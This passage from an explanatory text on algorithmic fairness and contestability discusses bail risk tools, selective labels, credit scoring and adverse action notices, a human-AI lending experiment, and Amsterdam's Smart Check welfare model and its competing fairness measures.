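If the court had given Loomis the formula, he could have recalculated his score, looked for mistakes and seen exactly how his sex affected it, which was one of his complaints. He could also have seen how his answers produced a predicted chance of rearrest. But the formula contains no information about offenders the police never caught. To dispute the label, Loomis would have needed a survey like Mitchell and Caudy's of the people whose records the developer used to build COMPAS. The court did warn judges of a possible problem with minority offenders' scores, but it gave them no way to correct an individual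 score.

### A score that anyone can recompute

Many American courts use a much simpler tool, the Public Safety Assessment, at the first hearing after an arrest. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), Kosuke Imai and colleagues explain that judges at this hearing mainly weigh the risk that the person will miss a court date and the risk that they will commit a new crime before the case ends. The assessment gives the judge a score for each risk.

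Its rules are public. On the scale for missed court dates, a defendant gets one point for a charge that was already pending, one for any previous conviction, two for a single missed date in the past two years or four for more than one, and one for any older missed date. The total, from 0 to 7, converts to a score from 1 to 6. A defendant whose file wrongly includes someone else's missed date can work out the correct score by hand.

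This removes the secrecy that Loomis complained about and makes errors in the file much easier to contest. The label for this scale is also fairly good, because the court itself knows who failed to appear. The scale for new crime, however, predicts new arrests, and some of its points come from past convictions, most of which began with an arrest. A defendant from Riverside could verify every point and the total, and still have a higher score than someone from Hillside who had done the same things.

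### Defendants whom a judge detained

Court data has a further problem, because a person in jail has almost no chance to miss a court date. In *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, Steging and Zbiegień (2026) examined 90,732 cases from Pennsylvania. Only 0.01% of the defendants whom judges had refused bail failed to appear, usually because of something extreme such as escape or death. A naive program would learn that the people judges considered most risky are the most likely to appear in court. Bail that a defendant can't afford has the same effect. When defendants had paid none or only part of their bail, 99.3% of cases ended with a court appearance, mostly because the defendant was in jail.

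These are selective labels, and Steging and Zbiegień compared five ways to handle them. A developer can keep the recorded label, count every detained person as someone who would have failed to appear, or leave detained people out. Two other options are to leave them out but give more weight to released people who resemble them, or to copy labels from the most similar released defendants. Each method requires an assumption that the developer cannot test with the data. Counting detention as failure, for instance, assumes that past judges were right about everyone they detained, which would preserve any prejudice in their decisions.

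The method of handling detained people usually changed the predictions more than the choice between three kinds of model. The exception was reweighting, which gave nearly the same predictions as leaving the detained people out.

Assigning outcomes to people who were detained also affects what a defendant can contest. Someone whose file wrongly records a missed hearing can show that they were there. But if a developer has labeled a detained person "would have failed to appear", nobody can disprove it, because the person was never released and had no chance to attend a hearing while free. A later defendant whose score depends on thousands of such labels may not know that they exist.

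### Strict and lenient judges

Researchers can recover some of the missing outcomes because courts often assign cases to judges more or less at random. *The causal impact of bail on case outcomes for indigent defendants* (2017) describes the method, which measures how often each judge releases people without bail compared with other judges in the same region handling the same type of crime. If chance decides who gets a lenient judge, lenient and strict judges see similar defendants.

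Suppose two judges each get 1,000 cases. The lenient judge releases 900 people, and 90 of them miss a court date. The strict judge releases 700, and 50 of them miss one. The lenient judge's 200 extra releases therefore led to 40 extra missed dates, which suggests that about 20% of the people released only by the lenient judge would fail to appear. This estimate assumes that the strict judge would release nobody whom the lenient judge would detain. It also doesn't cover the 100 people in each caseload whom even the lenient judge would detain.

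Researchers can use the same two judges to test an algorithm. They take the 900 people the lenient judge released, whose outcomes are all known, and count as detained the 200 the algorithm scores as riskiest. That leaves 700 releases, as many as the strict judge made. If 30 of these 700 missed a court date, compared with 50 of the strict judge's 700, the algorithm chose better than the strict judge.

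Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used this kind of comparison to study bail in New York City in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). In one simulation, their algorithm cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% without detaining more people. In another, it detained up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing missed court dates. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) also notes that such models could reduce racial disparities at the same time.

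This is strong evidence that a statistical model can improve on judges, even with data shaped by their past decisions. It helped that New York judges were supposed to consider only the risk of a missed court date, which does not depend on where police patrol. Because arrests do depend on this, the result gives less reason to trust a model that predicts them. The result is also about prediction, and judges may not follow the predictions. Steging and Zbiegień cite a large randomised trial in which giving judges the Public Safety Assessment made little difference to whom they detained.

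Judges may know things that the data leave out, such as how a defendant behaved in court or whether relatives came to the hearing. *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) warns that estimates of what detained people would have done can therefore be badly wrong. Its method lets researchers assume an unrecorded characteristic that affects both the judge's decision and the defendant's conduct, and see how strong those effects would have to be to change their conclusions.

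Current work relies more on experiments. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) analyses a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, which tested whether the Public Safety Assessment improved judges' choices between cash bail and release on a promise to return. *Triage Score* (2026) uses another randomised trial to assess the tool and build a new score that accounts for what would happen to a person under each possible decision. Random assignment allows a fair comparison of cases with and without a recommendation, but it does not show what a defendant would have done if the judge had decided otherwise. The researchers, too, must usually use arrests to measure new crime.

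## Lending: reasons for refusal and what they leave out

Eric Loomis could not find out how his answers had produced his COMPAS score. An American refused a loan is in a better position, because the bank must give its main reasons and the applicant can dispute errors in the records behind them. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the 1976 legislative history, in which lawmakers wanted applicants to learn, for example, that they had lived in the area too briefly, had changed jobs recently or already owed too much. Lenders have sent such notices for about half a century, so credit is a long-running and very large test of what giving reasons and allowing disputes can achieve.

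### How a score becomes a list of reasons

*Comment for 1002.9*, official commentary from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, says that a lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If the lender used a scoring system, the reasons it gives for a refusal must be factors that the system actually scored, and it may not leave out a principal one. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but suggests that more than four are unlikely to help.

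A simple scoring system adds up points for each factor, so the lender needs a way to work out which factors hurt the applicant most. The commentary describes two ways to do this. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or among all applicants. The factors with the largest shortfalls become the reasons given for refusal.

Suppose Rosa needs 200 points for a loan and gets 160.

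| Factor | Rosa | Average, just passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past payments | 70 | 68 | none | 75 | 5 |
| Length of credit history | 20 | 40 | 20 | 45 | 25 |
| Use of credit limits | 45 | 50 | 5 | 65 | 20 |
| Types of loan | 15 | 22 | 7 | 30 | 15 |
| Time at current address | 10 | 22 | 12 | 20 | 10 |
| Total | 160 | 202 | | 235 | |

If the bank gives Rosa two reasons, one will be the length of her credit history. The other will be her time at her current address if the bank compares her with people who narrowly passed, or her use of credit limits if it compares her with all applicants. The commentary allows both methods, and any other that gives substantially similar results.

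The bank does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against Rosa. It can write "length of residence" without adding that she moved too recently. If the age of her car had been a principal reason, the bank would have to name it, even if she could not see how it related to repaying a loan. She also cannot learn from a reason what would have been enough for approval. With a credit history as long as the average applicant's, she would have had 185 points, and the bank would still have refused her.

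More complex models make the reasons for a refusal harder to work out, but lenders have the same duty to give them. The CFPB said so in *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022). A further circular, CFPB (2023), dealt with lenders who pick reasons from a standard checklist that doesn't match the real ones. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, but the commentary still requires accurate reasons.

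### What a dispute can correct

Much of the information in Rosa's score comes from a credit bureau, a company that collects records of people's debts and payments. The regulation's sample refusal notice, which CustomsMobile reproduces, tells applicants that the bureau played no part in the decision and cannot explain it. But Rosa can get a free copy of her report and dispute anything inaccurate or incomplete in it. The bureau and the lender that supplied the entry generally have 30 days to investigate.

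In a 2012 study by the Federal Trade Commission, 26% of consumers who checked their credit reports found at least one potentially important error. About 5% had errors whose correction would have moved them into a better score band, probably with a lower interest rate on a car loan, so the right to dispute an entry can save them money.

Sandler (2021), in *Disputes on Consumer Credit Reports*, used a sample of about five million credit records to study who disputes entries and what happens next. In mostly Black neighbourhoods, 2.8% of car loans opened between 2012 and 2019 had a recorded dispute, compared with 0.8% in mostly white ones. The gap shrank but did not disappear when Sandler compared people of similar age and credit score in neighbourhoods with similar incomes. People in mostly Black neighbourhoods could have more errors in their reports, or they could be refused credit more often,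 which prompts people to check their reports.

After a dispute appeared on the record, credit scores rose by an average of 6 points for car loans, 13 for student loans and 3 for credit cards. But a tenth of the people with disputes gained more than 40 points, and a tenth lost 30 or more. Scores also change from one quarter to the next for unrelated reasons, and some disputes end too quickly to show up in the data.

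The bureaus do not publish how often their own dispute systems help people, as ProPublica points out. For complaints that consumers sent through the CFPB, the three large bureaus reported in 2021 that they gave relief, usually a change to the credit report, in fewer than 2% of cases, down from nearly 25% earlier (CFPB, 2023). The number of these complaints rose from just over 150,000 in 2019 to more than five million in 2025.

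The CFPB blames abuse of the system for part of the increase and says the bureaus now correct or delete more entries. ProPublica counted more than 2.7 million complaints without relief since January 2025. It also found that TransUnion was giving relief about half as often as before and Experian hardly ever, as Sichelman recounts. Both accounts can be true, because the number of corrections can rise while the rate falls. NCLC (2026), a consumer advocacy group, criticises the bureaus for automating dispute handling.

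Suppose Rosa's dispute succeeds, and the bureau removes a late payment that belonged to someone with a similar name. Her points for past payments rise from 70 to 75, and her total rises to 165. She still doesn't get the loan, mainly because her credit history is short, and her file records its length correctly. The right to dispute incomplete information doesn't help either, because nobody can add a loan she never had.

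She also cannot check whether the bank treats similar applicants in the same way. Stewart uses a refused borrower like her as an example of someone who gets an explanation but no evidence. In the completed cases Stewart surveyed, people who obtained at least some evidence about the system won 101 of 109 cases, while those who obtained none won 1 of 11. Stewart warns that this difference probably reflects which cases reach court, so it does not show that people would have won the other ten cases if they had obtained evidence.

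### Thin files

A credit file records how someone handled past credit, so people whom lenders used to turn away have less in their files. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, call this "credit score hysteresis". Past inequality in access to credit leaves the next lender with unequal information about applicants, even if that lender treats every file alike.

To measure the effect on accuracy, they combined credit reports for 50 million Americans with property and marketing records. They estimated ethnicity from names and addresses, and used a credit bureau's estimates of income. They then tested how well VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, predicted whether mortgage applicants would fall at least 90 days behind on other debts over the next two years. On the usual ranking measure, where 0.5 is chance, its accuracy was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others,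 and 9% lower for the poorest quarter than for everyone else. Measured by R², the share of variation the score explains, accuracy was 18% lower for minority applicants and 16% lower for the poorest quarter.

One possible cause of the gap in accuracy is that developers fit a single model mostly to white and better-off borrowers. Blattner and Nelson tested this by training their own models on 364,979 applicants, using up to 219 facts from each credit report. They tried a separate model for each group, and then a single model that gave the groups equal weight. Neither made any real difference to the gap.

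Differences in the kinds of credit file people had explained much more of the gap in accuracy, about half of it. VantageScore's ranking measure was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. It was 0.72 for people with a serious default on their record and 0.82 for people with none. Minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two accounts, and about twice as likely to have a serious default.

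Most of the remaining gap was among people with no recorded default. Blattner and Nelson thought that some of them might have borrowed from payday lenders, who often don't report to the main credit bureaus, but adding payday loan records did not narrow the gap. Another possibility is that a first default is harder to predict for people with less stable incomes.

### Why noise costs good borrowers loans

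A noisy score can be too high as often as it is too low, so it may seem unlikely to hurt anyone in particular. But a lender who knows that a score is unreliable will sensibly give it less weight and assume that the applicant is closer to average. In a simplified version of Blattner and Nelson's model, the lender's best estimate of someone's creditworthiness is

estimate = w × s + (1 − w) × μ, with w = h / (h + h₀),

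where s is the person's score and μ is the average among similar applicants. The precision of the score, h, is 1 divided by the variance of its noise, and h₀ is 1 divided by the variance of true creditworthiness.

Suppose two groups have the same average score, 50, and one applicant from each group scores 70. The lender's estimate for each applicant gives weight w to the applicant's score and the remaining weight to the group average, and the lender approves anyone whose estimate is above 60. If w is 0.8 for the first applicant, the estimate is 66 and the lender approves the loan. Blattner and Nelson estimated that the noise in minority applicants' scores had a standard deviation 2.2 times as large as for other applicants. If the second applicant's score is that much noisier, w falls to 0.45 and the estimate is 59. The lender refuses the second applicant, even though both applicants have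 the same score and neither file contains an error.

Noise can also help weak applicants, who benefit from being treated as average if the cut-off is below the average. But for the American mortgage market overall, Blattner and Nelson estimated that making credit scores equally precise for minority and other applicants would reduce the gap in their approval rates by up to half. Nearly half of the extra approvals for minority applicants would go to people whom lenders had refused even though lending to them made economic sense. These figures depend on a model of how lenders behave that assumes noise and risk are both normally distributed, but the model's estimates of the gap in accuracy were close to those from the credit reports.

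Lending data also has selective labels, since a refused mortgage has no repayment record. Blattner and Nelson partly got around this by checking whether refused applicants kept up with their credit cards, car loans and home-equity loans. More than 90% of all applicants had at least one loan on file.

The other approach resembles the comparison of strict and lenient judges. Regulators periodically examine whether banks serve their local communities, and banks lend more just before an examination. The additional loans show how people just below the usual cut-off repay, but they provide little evidence about applicants far below it. Applicants with no other loans also have no repayments to check.

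### Algorithms compared with loan officers

A refused applicant might not do better with a human lender. *Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) cites a finding by Bartlett and colleagues (2022) that algorithmic lenders discriminate substantially less than face-to-face lenders. It also describes research by Howell and colleagues (2024), in which automating loan processing increased lending to Black-owned firms, most of all where lenders' racial hostility had been strongest. In a third study, a machine-learning lender made better decisions than a crowd of individual investors and was less biased against disadvantaged borrowers, though some bias remained.

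Other evidence is less favourable. Blattner and Nelson cite research suggesting that more flexible models can reduce approvals for disadvantaged groups. They also cite an earlier version of Bartlett and colleagues' work, in which online lenders still gave some groups worse terms.

These findings are compatible. Automation can remove a loan officer's reaction to an applicant's face or accent, which matters a great deal if the officer is prejudiced. But the model still uses the same thin credit file.

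### An experiment with biased loan predictions

Many lenders have a person make the final decision with a model's help. An explanation might allow that person to notice and correct the model's bias. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*. They recruited 369 online participants in the United States and kept 350 after attention checks.

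The researchers started with about 14,000 real loans from Prosper, an online lending site. The data did not include gender, so they invented one for each borrower. Among men, three repaid on time for every two who were late, and among women the ratio was reversed. They also invented a university for each borrower, choosing from mixed colleges and women's colleges. They then trained some models with gender as a feature and others with university in its place, as a proxy for gender.

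Each participant saw ten loan applicants, one at a time, with five facts about the loan and borrower plus the borrower's gender or university. The model predicted that three of the five men and two of the five women would repay on time. Participants then judged whether each applicant would repay. Of the 350 participants, 206 also saw a chart of how much each fact had raised or lowered the prediction, and 144 did not.

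After the first ten applicants, the researchers told everyone that the model had approved women at only about 65% of the rate for men, below the 80% threshold regulators use. Some participants in the university groups also saw how strongly each college was associated with women or men. The others learned only that proxies can cause bias, as when postcodes stand in for race. Everyone then judged ten more applicants.

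Participants rated the model's fairness on a five-point scale. The researchers also measured the parity of participants' decisions, which is the approval rate for women divided by the rate for men. Asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

| Change | Gender model: perceived fairness | Gender model: parity | University model: perceived fairness | University model: parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
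| Adding explanations | −0.89* | −0.13* | +0.11 | −0.10* |
| Disclosing the bias, without explanations | −0.29 | +0.09 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Disclosing the bias and the correlation, without explanations | | | −0.42* | +0.06 |
| Disclosing the bias, with explanations | −0.01 | +0.09 | −0.43* | +0.10* |
| Disclosing the bias and the correlation, with explanations | | | −0.66* | +0.16* |

Explanations made participants much more likely to notice bias when the chart showed gender, but not when it showed university. In both cases, explanations made decisions less equal. They lowered the approval rate for women by 13 percentage points when the model used gender and by 7 points when it used university, but did not significantly change the rate for men. Participants' decisions were still fairer on average than those of the model alone.

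The participants' written comments suggest why. Without explanations, people relied on their own ideas about colleges, and one had never heard of Kenyon. With explanations, some adopted the model's assessment and wrote that an applicant from a women's college had not gone to a good college. Knowing about the bias did not persuade everyone, and one participant wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

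Disclosure worked best together with explanations. Participants who saw explanations approved 10 percentage points more women when they were also told about both the bias and the correlation, and parity rose by 0.16. But much of this improvement only undid the harm from the explanations. Participants who had explanations and both disclosures saw the model as less fair than those who had neither, but their parity was only 0.03 higher, which was not statistically significant. For the gender model, the difference in parity was 0.01.

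Explanations also appeared to make decisions more accurate, by 4 percentage points with the gender model and 2 with the university model. These gains are a misleading measure of good judgement because the researchers had to estimate the correct answers for their altered applicants, and the estimates included the invented link between gender and repayment. Participants who went along with the bias therefore scored higher, as a model does when its test labels have the same faults as its training labels.

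The experiment has other limitations. The participants were not loan officers. No group judged the second ten applicants without a disclosure, so practice could have contributed to the changes, though probably not much, since disclosing the bias without explanations had no significant effect. The proxy was also unusually easy to identify, because a women's college is an obvious sign of gender once someone mentions it, whereas a real model may combine many weak signs.

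Most related experiments suggest that people can notice bias without correcting it. Goyal and colleagues describe a 2023 rental housing study by Wang and colleagues in which explanations made decisions less fair, even after participants stopped seeing the model's predictions. In another study, by Schoeffer and colleagues (2022), explanations that highlighted protected features made people less confident that the model was fair and more likely to overrule it, sometimes with less fair results.

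Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, showed more than 160 people predictions of reoffending from a model that used race. Different kinds of explanation were better at exposing different problems. A counterfactual about race points directly to unfair treatment in an individual case, while a description of how the model works overall does not. Most of this earlier research used models with race or gender as an input, so it supports the result for gender more than the result for universities.

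### Choosing a flattering explanation

The researchers decided what to show in these experiments, but a lender decides for itself and can make a refusal look better without saying anything false. If Rosa's bank compares her with people who just passed, it has to name her time at her current address, which might lead her to ask who tends to move often and why. The bank can instead compare her with all applicants and name her use of credit limits, which sounds like her own responsibility.

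The bank can also change the listed reasons, without changing the model's decision, by dividing a factor into smaller ones. Suppose it scores time at the current address and time at the previous address separately, so Rosa's shortfall of 12 points becomes two shortfalls of 6. "Types of loan", with a shortfall of 7, then takes second place on the list, and her address drops off.

The rule against leaving out a principal reason limits this, and a list of four reasons would have included her address under either method. A regulator could limit it further by requiring every lender to use the same method and disclose the points.

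### Searching for a less discriminatory model

A lender can also check for unequal results itself, before anyone complains, and search for a model that reduces them. Many models can predict repayment about equally well, and one of them may approve more people from a disadvantaged group than the model the lender uses.

The lender trains many candidates with different features and settings. It can also have the training program minimise

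prediction error + λ × gap in approval rates,

and try different values of λ. A larger λ makes the program accept more prediction error in return for a smaller gap. The lender then tests each candidate on held-out loans, comparing accuracy and approval rates. If it has no record of race, it can estimate race from names and addresses, as Blattner and Nelson did. Finally, it decides how much accuracy it is willing to lose and picks the candidate with the most equal approval rates within that limit.

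Suppose a lender tests four candidates on 1,000 past loans and will accept up to five more mistakes than the most accurate one makes.

| Candidate | Correct predictions | Approval rate for the disadvantaged group, as a share of the other group's |
|---|---|---|
| A | 850 | 0.70 |
| B | 849 | 0.78 |
| C | 848 | 0.85 |
| D | 820 | 0.95 |

The lender chooses C, which is a large improvement even though it makes two more mistakes. No individual appeal could have led to this change, because an applicant whom A refused could have shown that her file was wrong or her circumstances unusual, but not that a better model was available.

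However, the lender judges accuracy by its old labels. Suppose its staff used to forgive some customers' late payments but recorded late payments by customers in the disadvantaged group as defaults, so 40 of the 1,000 loans are labelled "default" when they should be labelled "repaid". If C would have refused all 40 borrowers and D would have approved them, correcting the labels lowers C's score to 808 and raises D's to 860, which means D was already more accurate than C, as well as more equal.

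The search is still useful, because approval rates do not depend on the labels. In this example, the lender could choose D by accepting a greater loss of measured accuracy. But without checking the labels, it would not know whether it was correcting old mistakes or making loans that people could not repay. American lenders have had less legal reason to search since July 2026, when the CFPB stopped recognising disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

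Thin files also limit the search. It can find a model that approves more people with short credit histories, but Blattner and Nelson's failed attempts to close the accuracy gap suggest that the model will not be much better at predicting which of them will repay. The held-out loans are not enough to check this, because they include only people whom the lender approved. A lender could learn about some of the people its rules have excluded by approving a random sample of applicants just below its cut-off and recording whether they repay. It would lose money on some of these loans, but the applicants who repaid would have a longer credit history the next time they applied.

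## Amsterdam's welfare check: an explainable system with human review

From 2019 Amsterdam developed Smart Check, a model for finding welfare applications that might contain serious mistakes, and tried to address the usual objections to such models before using it. The city had good reason to be careful. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how the Dutch national government, relying partly on an algorithm, wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. Most were migrants or the children of migrants, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

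In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and refers suspicious ones to investigators. The investigators can ask for bank records, summon the applicant to city hall and sometimes visit the home unannounced, and the applicant may have to wait longer for the money. By the city's figures, more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening, hoping to investigate fewer people and find mistakes in a larger share of cases. The city expected this to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

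### The safeguards

The model used 15 features, including earlier benefits, the applicant's assets and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They also chose a type of model whose calculations people can read.

*Researchworthiness*, the city's entry for the system in the public Algorithm Register, lists the data sources and the assessments the city carried out, including one on data protection and one on human rights. It also describes the human checks. When the model flagged an application, an employee of the enforcement department first decided whether it was worth investigating. If so, a colleague investigated and gave advice, and someone from another department made the final decision. Staff had training and written instructions to keep them from trusting the model too much. They could also refer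 an application that the model had not flagged.

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 welfare recipients and advocates, did not. City staff presented the plan to the council in late 2021, but its members were still not persuaded after two more meetings. In March 2022 they advised the city to stop, arguing that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's data this way was disproportionate. According to a project overview by the City of Amsterdam, they also considered it discriminatory to treat someone's year of birth as a sign of fraud.

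The developers removed age and some other features and continued the project. This was contestability in the broad sense, since people the model would affect changed its design before it scored a real application. But their advice led the developers to change only the features, not the labels.

### How an explainable boosting machine works

Smart Check was an "explainable boosting machine", a kind of model that Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, released as free software. It has a lookup table for each feature. To score an applicant, a program finds the applicant's value in every table, reads off a contribution and adds the contributions up:

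total = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅),

where β₀ is a starting value, x₁ is the applicant's value for feature 1, and f₁ is the table for that feature. The program then converts the total into a probability, as logistic regression does. The difference is that logistic regression has one weight per feature, so each extra address would always count the same, while a table can treat the second address as harmless and the fourth as a strong warning. The model can also include tables for pairs of features.

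*Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting* (Nori, Caruana and colleagues, 2021) describes how the program fills in the tables. It first divides the values of each feature into bins with roughly equal numbers of past cases. For one feature at a time, it groups neighbouring bins and finds the average error of the current predictions in each group. It adds a small fraction of that error, perhaps a hundredth, to the feature's table, then recalculates the errors before moving to the next feature. It cycles through all the features hundreds or thousands of times. Because the steps are so small, the order of the features hardly matters.

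Suppose Samir applies for welfare and his score comes from these invented entries:

| Item | Samir | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | −0.1 |
| Earlier benefits | Yes | +0.3 |
| Assets | €2,000 | −0.2 |
| Addresses on file | Four | +0.5 |
| Twelve other features | | −0.1 |
| Total | | +0.4 |

A total of 0.4 corresponds to a probability of 0.60. Smart Check flagged anyone above 0.56, so it would have flagged Samir. If he had one address, which contributes −0.1, his probability would be 0.45 and his application would pass. This breakdown is the model's exact calculation, whereas LIME's is an approximation. Using a model that can be broken down this way doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy much. On the Adult income data, Nori and colleagues' model of this kind scored 0.928 on the usual ranking measure, the same as a more complicated tree-based model and better than logistic regression,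 which scored 0.907.

A readable table can still contain an entry that makes no sense. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026), which uses the same kind of model for wind farms, points out that an expert may not be able to justify the model's explanations, and proposes letting experts prune or extend the model after training. An expert in Amsterdam could have asked why four addresses add 0.5. The answer would be that, in past cases, the city had labelled people with four addresses as worth investigating more often than otherwise similar people. Those people may have made more mistakes, or investigators may have been stricter with them, and the entry would be the same in either case.

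### Past investigations as labels

The model was trained on 3,400 past investigations. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the technical account of an audit by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, explains that the label was "investigation-worthy". The city admitted that this was open to subjective interpretation. Sennay Ghebreab, whose university laboratory the city consulted, warned that a model trained on such records would inherit historic biases.

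Even a careful investigator has to decide what counts as fraud. In *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a study for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, Weerts (2026) asks how an organisation distinguishes deliberate fraud from an honest mistake. People whose first language is not Dutch may make more mistakes on a Dutch form. If those mistakes are labelled as fraud in the training data, a model will rate these people as more likely to commit fraud.

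The training records covered only people whom someone had already chosen to investigate, so the labels were selective. The city had labelled more than 50% of these cases investigation-worthy, whereas in practice caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people.

### The first model's errors

In May 2022 the city tested the model on applications from the previous year. Experts re-investigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality than Dutch nationals, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one.

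That same month, the City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) warned that AI could spread harmful patterns on a large scale, often because a model used sensitive information such as age or gender. Smart Check did not use age, gender or nationality, but its errors still differed by nationality.

European privacy law prevented the city from handing over individual records, so Lighthouse Reports wrote tests, city staff ran them on the real data, and the journalists received the totals. Their percentages for the first model are enough to work out what happened to 1,000 people in each group:

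| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, label "worthy" | 209 | 353 |
| Flagged, label "not worthy" | 137 | 177 |
| Not flagged, label "worthy" | 261 | 244 |
| Not flagged, label "not worthy" | 393 | 226 |
| **Share flagged** | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| **Wrongly flagged, as a share of everyone** | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| **False positive rate** | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| **Share of flags that were wrong** | 39.60% | 33.33% |

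The false positive rate is the share of people flagged among those who have done nothing wrong. It was 26% for Dutch applicants (137 of 530) and 44% for non-Dutch applicants (177 of 403), so non-Dutch applicants were much worse off on this measure. But a flag was more likely to be a mistake when the applicant was Dutch. A critic could use the same table to accuse the model of bias against either group.

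### Why the measures conflict

The cause is the difference in "worthy" labels, which went to 470 of every 1,000 Dutch people and 597 of every 1,000 non-Dutch people. Suppose the city improved the model so that, in both groups, it caught half of the "worthy" cases and 36% of its flags were wrong. Per 1,000 people in each group, it would correctly flag 235 Dutch people and about 299 non-Dutch people. With 36 wrong flags for every 64 correct ones, it would also flag about 132 of the 530 blameless Dutch people (25%) and 168 of the 403 blameless non-Dutch people (42%).

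So the gap in false positive rates is almost as wide as before. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), written about the dispute over COMPAS, puts this into one equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Here p is the share of the group with a positive label, PPV is the share of flags that are correct, and FNR is the share of positive cases the model misses. If PPV and FNR are equal for two groups but p is not, their false positive rates (FPR) must differ.

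*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves a similar result for scores before a cut-off is set. The conflict disappears if the groups have the same share of positive cases. It also disappears with perfect prediction. *The impossibility of "fairness"* (2017) notes that a model that never errs has equal error rates for everyone. Such a model would still flag the groups at different rates if their shares of positive cases differed.

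Setting a separate cut-off for each group can close the gap in false positive rates, but it treats equally risky people differently. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with two groups, in which 50% and 30% of people are positive and a given score means the same probability for both. With a cut-off of 0.50 for both groups, the false positive rates are 26.7% and 9.3%. Lowering the second group's cut-off to 0.30 raises its rate to 26.9%, almost the same as the first group's. But someone in the second group with a probability of 0.40 is then investigated, while someone in the first group with the same probability is not.

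Lighthouse Reports slightly overstates the problem when it says that narrowing one gap is mathematically guaranteed to widen another. The theorems show that all the gaps can't be closed at once, but a more accurate model could still narrow several of them together.

Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of each group's applicants whom the model wrongly flagged (13.70% and 17.68% in the table). It reasoned that a needless investigation is a burden that groups should bear equally. It rejected another measure, the share of flags that were wrong, which it saw as more about efficiency. The choice is defensible, but the denominator includes applicants with real mistakes, who cannot be wrongly flagged. If the model wrongly flagged exactly 150 of every 1,000 applicants in each group, a blameless Dutch applicant would have a 28% risk of being flagged (150 out of 530) and a blameless non-Dutch applicant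 a 37% risk (150 out of 403).

### What wrong labels do to the measures

All of this assumes the labels are correct. Suppose investigators had wrongly labelled 100 of the 597 "worthy" non-Dutch people. If the model flagged all 100, 277 of its 530 flags were wrong, not 177. That raises the share of wrong flags from 33% to 52% and the false positive rate from 44% to 55%. If the model flagged none of the 100, the share of wrong flags stays at 33% and the false positive rate falls to 35%, because there are more blameless people but the model flagged no more of them. A model trained on such labels would probably have flagged many of the 100, but the table doesn't show how many.

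The conflict between the measures would also shrink, since 497 "worthy" cases per 1,000 is close to the Dutch figure of 470. Only the share flagged would stay the same, because counting flags doesn't require knowing who deserved one. But whether flagging 53% of one group and 35% of the other was fair depends on how many people in each had made serious mistakes, and that count again depends on the labels.

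The model could have learned a bias from correct labels too. The city had also tested its caseworkers and found that they wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. Selective labels may explain why a model trained on their cases was instead biased against non-Dutch people and men. Suppose 70 in every 1,000 applicants in each group have made serious mistakes, and caseworkers refer all of them. For every 1,000 applicants in each group, they also refer 80 blameless Dutch people but only 47 blameless non-Dutch people.

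The records then hold 150 Dutch cases, 47% of them "worthy", and 117 non-Dutch cases, 60% of them "worthy". These are the shares behind the table, and they arise here even though every label is correct and there is no real difference between the groups. Because caseworkers had been too suspicious of Dutch applicants, a model trained on these records would learn that non-Dutch applicants are riskier.

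Either harsher judgment of non-Dutch people by investigators or a real difference could have produced the same numbers, and the records alone cannot show which. As Weerts points out, nobody can reliably estimate false positive rates without further assumptions either, because only people who were checked in the past have labels.

Investigating a random sample is the obvious solution, but some of the 14 data professionals Weerts interviewed in Dutch public and semi-public organisations explained why it is hard. Inspectors see little point in checking people who are almost certainly blameless, and violations can be so rare that the sample has to be very large. At the 3% fraud rate the Participation Council cited, investigating 1,000 random applicants would uncover about 30 cases of fraud and inconvenience about 970 other people.

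Samir could check that he had four addresses on file, but the evidence on whether they justified the 0.5 was in the files of 3,400 other people and of everyone the city had never investigated.

### Reweighting the training data

The developers knew that the city would cancel the project if they could not correct the bias, so they tried reweighting, which changes how much each past case counts during training. They gave cases labeled "worthy" more weight if the person had a Western nationality and less if not, and did the opposite for cases labeled "not worthy".

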